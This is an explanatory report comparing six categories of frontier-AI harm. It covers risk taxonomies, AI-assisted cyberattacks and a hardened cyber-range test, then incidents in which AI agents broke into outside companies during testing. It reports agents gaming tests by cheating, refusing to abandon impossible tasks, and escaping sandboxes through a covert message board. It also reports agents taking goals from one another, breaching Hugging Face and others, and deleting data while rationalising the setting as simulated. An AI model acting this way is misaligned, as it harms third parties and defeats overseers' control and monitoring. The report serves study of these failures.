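# Six categories of harm from frontier AI compared: cyber capability, agent actions, biosecurity, labour, information and the power grid

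## The six categories and how risk is described

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can handle many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the agents developers build on them. A frontier model from 2025 may be ordinary a year later.

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. It works independently on the user's behalf, whereas a chatbot waits for a question or an instruction, as Global Issues explained in *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). A chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody relies on it, but an agent can delete a file or enter a network before anyone has read its output.

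### The six categories

Cyber capability is the ability of an AI model to find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. People who repair software use the same ability, so harm begins only when a person or an agent uses it to attack a network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to December 2025, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

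The agent actions category covers harm that an AI agent causes by acting on outside systems without authorisation. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online AI platform. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found three conditions behind the breach: a goal that conflicted with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

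Biosecurity means protecting people, animals and plants from dangerous pathogens and toxins. AI weakens that protection if it helps someone make or release a biological weapon when they would have failed without it. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help novices in this way.

Labour harm is the loss of jobs, pay or job quality when employers use AI for work that people used to do. In early evidence, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few occupations, such as writing.

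Information harm affects what people believe and whether they can trust what they see and hear. It includes false answers from chatbots, messages designed to manipulate people, and imitations of real people. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Fraudsters have used cloned voices and faked video to trick executives into transferring millions.

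Harm to the power grid means shortages, higher costs or blackouts caused by AI's electricity use or by an AI-assisted attack. A data centre can be a large load, meaning a single site that draws enough power to affect the surrounding grid. If such a site switches to its own backup supply during a disturbance, the grid suddenly has more generation than demand, and operators must restore the balance within seconds.

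### Where the categories come from

Researchers have sorted AI risks in dozens of ways, and none of the main schemes contains exactly these six. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by the mechanism of harm. Malicious use covers people deliberately doing damage with AI, malfunctions cover systems failing or behaving in unexpected and harmful ways, and systemic risks arise from wide deployment across society and the economy. Their 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of capability and drops the environmental impacts included in the 2025 edition, so it has no category for electricity demand. The UN panel's preliminary report is broader, with seven domains, including one for "security, systems and environmental implications", as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

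*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), by a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiles 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and sorts them using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The journal version (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 sources.

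The earlier version attributes 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to humans, with the rest unclear or mixed. It classes 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These figures are based on how authors have described risks and don't measure how often the harms occur or how bad they are. The average source mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none mentioned all of them.

The table classifies the six categories under both schemes. Slattery and colleagues coded individual risks as the source documents presented them, so the last column gives only the most typical case for each category.

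| Category | Place in Bengio and colleagues | Domain in Slattery and colleagues | Typical cause: who, intent, timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Malicious use (cyberattacks) | Malicious actors and misuse (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm) | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Agent actions | Malfunctions (reliability, loss of control) | AI system safety, failures and limitations (conflicting goals, lack of robustness) | AI, intent disputed, before or after deployment |
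| Biosecurity | Malicious use (biological and chemical risks) | Malicious actors and misuse (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm) | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Labour | Systemic risks (labour market impacts) | Socioeconomic and environmental harms (inequality and job quality, devaluation of human effort) | Human, harm mostly unintended, after deployment |
| Information | Malicious use (criminal content, manipulation); malfunctions (fabricated answers) | Misinformation; malicious actors and misuse (influence at scale, fraud) | Human or AI, either intent, after deployment |
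| Power grid | None for electricity demand; an attack counts as malicious use | Socioeconomic and environmental harms (energy use of data centres); an attack counts as misuse | Human, unintended for demand, intentional for attack, before or after deployment |

Some of the six categories fit existing risk classifications poorly. Cyberattacks and biological weapons share a subdomain in MIT's taxonomy, so a count of its entries cannot separate them, while information harm is split across two domains. The Hugging Face breach is hard to place because it happened during a test, which would normally count as before deployment, but the victim was an outside company. "Malfunction" doesn't quite describe it either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes systems that fail at something people want from systems that succeed at something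 people do not want. The breach belongs in the second group because the agent succeeded in breaking into a real company.

A deeper problem is that the six categories are different kinds of thing. Cyber capability is something a model can do, agent actions are a way a system goes wrong, and labour and the grid are things that can be harmed. If an agent, acting without permission, hacks into a power company's network and cuts off the supply, the event belongs to cyber capability, agent actions and the grid, so anyone who adds up losses by category will count it three times. Chin uses a different set of six, which includes geopolitical risk and two kinds of loss of control but not labour or information, and remarks that the choice of categories in this literature seems fairly subjective.

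### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division missed a lot, and added a third perspective, structure, meaning the environment and incentives that surround a technology and that the technology itself changes. They distinguish the three by asking what would happen if one person had behaved differently. A less malicious user would remove a misuse risk and a more careful engineer would make an accident less likely, but a structural risk would stay roughly the same.

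Labour displacement is one of their examples. If AI makes it more attractive to replace workers with capital, people can lose their livelihoods even though every system works as designed and nobody misuses it. Growing electricity demand fits the same description, since one developer's decision not to build a data centre may leave room for another developer to build one.

Structural pressures such as competition can also contribute to what looks like an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which commentators first blamed on a poor vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking, but engineers had turned that system off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors.

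The labels misuse, accident and structural risk work better as questions to ask about an event than as exclusive categories. The online essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structural risk as overlapping with the other two. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between misuse and accident. The Hugging Face breach may belong there, since the UN panel's default reading is that basic cybersecurity practices were missing. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use a newer trio of misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong goals) and systemic risk, and they also expect most real cases to mix causes.

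### From capability to harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the damage, when the relevant causal chain is often much longer. A causal chain is the series of steps from an AI capability, or its use, to a harm. A control point is a step at which someone can prevent or reduce that harm.

Chin describes a short chain for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The hazard is a model with the relevant capability, the event is the release of an agent such as a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A fuller version would add that somebody must want to carry out an attack, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory. Every step is necessary, so blocking any one stops the attack. The chain from automation to a lost job has far fewer points where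 it would naturally stop, because each step is usually legal and profitable for whoever takes it.

Uplift measures what AI contributes to such a chain. It is the extra ability a person gains from AI over what they could do with other available tools, including textbooks and search engines. A model that recites published facts about a virus may alarm its testers but give no uplift. Bengio and colleagues define a related measure, marginal risk, as how much releasing a model raises risk beyond the level that existing models and other technologies already pose. Both measures suit cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, where a person is trying to cause harm. They are of little use for the power grid, where harm can come from the amount of computing alone.

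### Risk as a set of scenarios

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four senses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. In an example of the fourth sense, a 1% chance of wrong medical advice and an average liability of $500,000 give an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought the multiplied version misleading. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set:

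R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick do not define risk as probability multiplied by damage, because very different risks can then look the same. For example, a 1-in-10 yearly chance of losing $10 million and a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of losing $100 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million a year, but a firm can insure itself against the first, while the second could bankrupt the insurer. Kaplan and Garrick instead order the scenarios by damage and plot, for each level of damage, the probability of a loss at least that large. They define risk as the whole curve, and the expected loss is only its average. Tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, is at the far end of the curve. An expert ranking reduces the whole curve to one position on a list, and a legal definition of catastrophic risk usually covers part of the tail.

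Engineers still work this way: Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes. Applying the method to the six categories is harder, for reasons that Kaplan and Garrick partly foresaw:

- Damage may come in several kinds, such as deaths and lost property, and the curve then becomes a surface. The six categories involve deaths, wages, public trust and hours without electricity, which have no common unit.
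- Scenarios should not overlap, or the same event will enter the sum more than once. The six categories do overlap.
- The probabilities are themselves uncertain. Kaplan and Garrick replace the single curve with a family of curves that shows how confident the analyst is, and for AI that family would often be very wide.
- No list of scenarios is complete. They add a category for everything that nobody has thought of and estimate its probability from the evidence, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. With a technology that changes every few months, a quiet record is weak evidence.

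Accumulative harm is even harder to describe with this method. It builds up through many small effects, with no single triggering event and so no obvious moment to list as a scenario. Examples would be fewer openings for junior staff each year, or a slow loss of trust in recorded speech. An analyst can still describe a path over ten years and give it a probability, but the answer will depend on where the analyst chooses to start and end the path. Kasirzadeh uses "accumulative" more narrowly, for small disruptions that weaken society until some trigger brings an unrecoverable collapse. In the broader sense used here, accumulative harm can be serious without ending in collapse.

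### The six as a portfolio

A portfolio of harms is the six categories considered together, including how large each one is, how they are linked, and how they compete for limited money, staff and attention. The term comes from finance, and the comparison partly holds, because a government needs to know whether a cyberattack and a power failure are likely to happen in the same week, just as an investor needs to know whether holdings will fall in value together.

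Unlike an investor, who picks holdings for their return and can sell one that becomes too dangerous, society cannot sell its exposure to an engineered pathogen. It can reduce the risk, shift it onto someone else, or prepare to bear the loss. It also cannot always give up the hazard and keep the benefit, because attackers and the people who repair software use the same skill to find flaws.

Kaplan and Garrick open their paper by remarking that people cannot avoid risk, only choose between risks. They hold that a risk is acceptable only together with the costs and benefits of the option that brings it. If a safer design costs more, they would ask whether the money could remove a larger risk elsewhere, such as through safer cars or cleaner drinking water. A government that can afford either better pathogen screening or spare grid capacity, but not both, faces the same question.

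## Cyber capability: from finding a flaw to damaging a network

A break-in usually has five steps. The attacker finds a flaw, turns it into a working attack, enters a network, spreads to more valuable machines, and then causes a loss, for example by stealing data or locking files until the victim pays. AI has made the first four steps faster and cheaper. The size of the loss still depends heavily on the victim, especially how soon it notices the intruder and whether it can restore its systems.

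### How an attack proceeds and where it can fail

Finding flaws used to require scarce experts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that public disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. This growth isn't all bad, because many people who look for flaws want to repair them. If the software's maker fixes a flaw before any attacker learns of it, the flaw doesn't lead to an attack.

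A flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so users have no patch to install. A patch protects everyone who installs it, but the changed code also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may find AI more useful for studying patches and public disclosures than for discovering new zero-days.

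Attackers do not always need an exploit to enter a network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found AI agents getting in through passwords left in shared code, missing login checks and badly configured services. These weaknesses are not new, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), but agents search exhaustively and cost little to run. In minutes, they can find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Organisations can block this kind of entry by connecting fewer systems to the internet and removing old credentials.

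The first machine an intruder reaches is often of little value, so the intruder spreads by collecting more passwords and permissions until it controls the systems that matter. Defenders can slow the intruder by dividing the network into separate parts, and can catch it by watching for unusual activity. They now have less time to do so. CyberInsider, citing Google's findings for the third quarter of 2026, reported that one criminal group used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours.

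Avoiding detection seems to be the weakest skill of current agents. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, found average success of 100% in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% in evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, 85% and 51% respectively on the same tasks, so evasion hardly improved while the other skills did. The NCSC also finds agent attacks easy to detect, though it warns that later tools may put more emphasis on stealth.

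If detection fails, recovery can still limit the loss. With working backups, a company that may otherwise be closed for weeks may be running again the next day. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers but not to change their basic goals, so the familiar preparations for theft, extortion and disruption remain useful.

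### The December 2026 range test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for testing attacks and defences. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for the hardest so far.

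Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate areas for office work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software that automatically guards individual computers. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but in this one the models had to find a route that AISI had not planted.

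Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research area, and AISI gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Result | Median time per run | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
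| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

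Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat Zero Energy, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. If the rate were 78%, twelve straight successes would occur about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Because all twelve runs attacked the same network, they are much weaker evidence of how many other networks the model could defeat.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

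- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its technical report, cautions that the results therefore do not reflect public use. With safeguards on, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Nobody was defending the network. The automatic protection was running, but no security team or AI system responded to what the intruder did.
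- A mistake in the router's settings gave the models an unintended foothold. They could make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards.
- One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, real users or legacy systems. A real network could be harder to attack because a larger network gives an intruder more to search, or easier because legacy systems and careless users often provide an easier way in.

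The test's most serious limitation is probably that it had no defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for more than 15 hours, so a security team with good monitoring would have had many chances to notice it, particularly if its evasion is as weak as Irregular's figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest. The foothold is also a limitation, because it let the models skip part of the entry step. But GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, failed every attempt on the same range, so the easy conditions alone cannot explain the newer models' success.

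The test may also understate what skilled users could do with the models. AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's framework demands stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a High threshold for cyber capability and, above it, a Critical one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines two ways for a model to reach Critical:

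1. Without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity level, and write working exploits for them, in many hardened critical systems in the real world.
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from beginning to end.

A model needs to meet only one of these conditions. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then unreleased. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. "Cannot rule out" is a deliberately cautious standard, and OpenAI acted without waiting for certainty. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

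OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. The range test mainly provides evidence about the second condition, since the models were given a goal and worked out the attack themselves. It cannot settle the first condition, which concerns many real critical systems, because the test used only one simulated company.

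Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The conflict with the Zero Energy case may reflect different definitions of "hardened". Zero Energy followed many good security practices but had a router error, a missing protection and slightly outdated software, so a stricter tester might not call it fully hardened.

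The threshold also describes what a model can do rather than the damage people do with it. A model above the threshold may cause little harm if its safeguards work, and criminals already attack networks with weaker models. The NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks largely to freely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. OpenAI's safeguards cannot stop someone running another developer's model on their own computer.

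### What attackers have done so far

In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack run entirely by AI (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the system combined several AI agents that watched widely used software for new patches, worked out what each patch revealed, and wrote and launched an exploit. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

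Google inferred from comments in the attackers' code that they spoke Russian, but did not name a group or government. Comments are easy to fake, so the code is better evidence of how the system worked than of who owned it. The tools left many traces, which fits the other evidence that agents are poor at hiding. People still built and launched the system. It started from published patches, so installing updates promptly would have protected many of its targets.

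Google has reported its first case of an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering it early.

Google counted an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026, then 22 in August 2026. The counts include only flaws that attackers were caught using, so better detection could explain part of the rise. They also include attacks made without AI, and the August figure covers only one month. Greig reported that as recently as September, Google attributed the year's growth in exploitation to fast, targeted use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

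Switzerland confirmed its first attacks by AI agents in late November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes five cases, of which four succeeded. Three of the five targets were critical infrastructure operators, which in Switzerland include suppliers of electricity, water and telecommunications. The attackers got into two of those three. The Swiss cybersecurity agency reported no major disruption and did not name the victims. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

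The four-in-five success rate in the Swiss cases can't be applied to agent attacks in general, because victims came forward voluntarily and a company is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The cases do show that agents can get into important organisations, and that a break-in does not always lead to serious damage.

Agencies in other countries describe the same pattern. Italy's national incident response team observed agents breaking into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which disabled internet-facing services.

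### Why published counts do not measure damage

The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* collects published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers are said, or credibly suspected, to have used AI. It held 289 reports by 17 November 2026. The third column below counts attacks in which the AI worked wholly or partly on its own, rather than only assisting a person.

| Year | Reports | AI did attack work |
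|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

AI did attack work in 16% of reports in 2025 and 45% in 2026. Across all years, the database lists 25 attacks as run by AI alone, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as run by a human with AI assistance. Google described its November case as the first with no human at any stage, so the database's standard for autonomy is probably looser.

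The evidence varies in quality. The database grades 146 reports as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers. Several early entries are frauds that used cloned voices or faked video calls rather than network break-ins, and these belong mainly to information harm.

The database carries a warning that its counts cover only what people noticed and wrote up. The counts may exaggerate the growth in attacks, because security firms now look for signs of AI and journalists are eager to report them. They may also miss many attacks, because victims often stay silent and investigators cannot always tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit. Each operation counts as one entry, whether it hit one small company or thousands of systems.

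An estimate of the extra damage D that AI causes would need a comparison with a world without it:

D = N₁s₁L₁ − N₀s₀L₀

N is the number of attacks, s is the share that succeed, and L is the average loss from a successful attack. The subscript 1 refers to the world with AI, and 0 to the same world without it. Published reports contain partial data on N₁ and very little on the other five quantities. If criminals only hand their existing work to agents, reports of AI attacks will rise steeply but total damage will hardly change.

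There appears to be no reliable public total for money lost to AI-assisted break-ins, and the evidence on the number of attacks is mixed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The NCSC later found a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks specifically, but this doesn't show how much total losses have grown.

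### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Optimists argue that the skill that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders, who can use it first. Software makers have their own code and can search it before release, and one good patch can protect millions of users. One sign of this is that the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

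Attackers have used only a tiny fraction of the flaws that researchers find. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, while the US cybersecurity agency counted more than 67,000 newly published ones by late September. But 141 is already more than the 127 exploited in all of 2025, and the monthly average has risen by about two-thirds. Repairing many minor flaws does not make up for leaving a serious one open on a machine that faces the internet.

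Defenders can also rule out whole classes of flaw with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. A proof checker can confirm the proof, so no one has to trust its author. Each proof covers only the property it states, so it does not protect against a password left in shared code, the kind of weakness the NCSC has seen agents exploit.

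Finding a flaw can help defenders, but a patch protects them only once they install it. Early in 2026 an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day. An organisation that took 30 days to install the patch would have been exposed for 26 of them, compared with 10 if the attackers had needed 20 days.

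Faster attackers do not always succeed. After the makers of PHP, a programming language common on websites, patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work. Still, an attacker needs only one working exploit. After the range test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

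Many organisations will struggle to patch that quickly, for reasons that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, set out in September. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or fails, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent works on live systems, where a bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each risky action and take responsibility for it. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and thinks organisations cannot yet rely on automated defence.

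Chismon's argument applies more to people who run networks than to people who write software. A proof checker gives a defender's AI a signal as clear as any an attacker gets, and a software maker can test a patch before releasing it. AI may therefore make new software much safer while leaving older networks easier to attack, at least for some years. The organisations most at risk are those that depend on old systems and have few staff to update them.

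## AI agents that act on outside systems without permission

This category covers harm that nobody intends, unlike the cyberattacks described so far. A person gives an AI agent a legitimate task, and the agent enters or damages a system that was not meant to be part of the task. If an agent breaks into a company's network while looking for the answer to a test question, the loss may be as large as in a criminal attack, but there is no attacker to arrest or deter.

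The difference also affects who can prevent the harm. A developer chooses its own agents' tasks, tools and network connections, and can switch the agents off.

### From an assigned task to someone else's system

An agent starts with a goal, such as retrieving a hidden piece of text from a target computer, and has tools and permissions that determine what those tools can reach. It acts on somebody else's system without permission when it misjudges its setting, for example by treating a real company as part of an exercise, or when it ignores limits it has recognised in order to reach the goal. If the people responsible notice late, the agent may have days to do further damage.

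Developers can intervene at every step by letting an agent abandon a task it cannot solve, giving it only the access it needs, training it to stop when it is unsure of its permission, blocking connections to outside systems, and monitoring its work closely enough to halt it. Access limits are probably the most dependable because they work however the agent reasons, but they fail if the barrier has a flaw.

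Many companies rely on weaker controls. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the US Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to watch models under test, or try to restrain the models through written instructions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling their deployment.

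### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July breach to training runs in May. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that restrict what a program can reach. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents for many of these runs, but the sandboxes could use an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually came to use the service as a shared message board, and two weeks later an agent used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

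One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled the next problem did not know how significant the activity was. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic took the service down. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July, the agents had created a new board and were back on the internet.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. OpenAI concludes that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. The figures fit that conclusion, although agents with hard tasks may also have had more time to find the board.

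Stuck agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 9 July one broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. The next day another found login details for Hugging Face accounts on the open internet and shared them. Over the following days agents used these logins and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and take a limited amount of private data.

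Most of the agents had already obtained their flags by cheating. Some had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version did not include the check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, ten days after the break-in at Modal, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. The California Attorney General's Office disputes this order of events in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Either way, Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its agents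 were responsible.

According to the complaint, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*). Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks working full-time on repairs. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

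OpenAI found four patterns of misaligned behaviour. The agents cheated to earn a higher score, kept attempting tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation and adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents judged the activity unethical and left the board.

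OpenAI had also left out safeguards that its customers get. In later tests, adding the instructions and supporting software from its public product reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had also not been running the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors using lessons from this incident, so this result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

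After the breach, OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now trains models to report broken tasks or stop safely. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. These incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, according to TechSpot. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026.

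All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company. Each model had to find a flag on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The instructions also did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked login details to enter a security company's database | Kept describing the setting as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real |
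| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica, then stopped on realising the mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
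| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took that reasoning at face value. In September it said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now attributes the incidents to the configuration mistake and to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

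Anthropic changed its mind partly because of resampling experiments. Researchers restarted a model from a point in the original run, edited the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. Clearer signs that the system was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run but carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

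Each Claude model worked alone on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt by any model to hide its misbehaviour. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

### Meta, Google and an ordinary user's loss

Two more developers have confirmed similar break-ins. A Meta model entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google's Gemini did the same to three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Four of the leading developers have now been affected, so it is hard to blame one careless laboratory or one unusual model.

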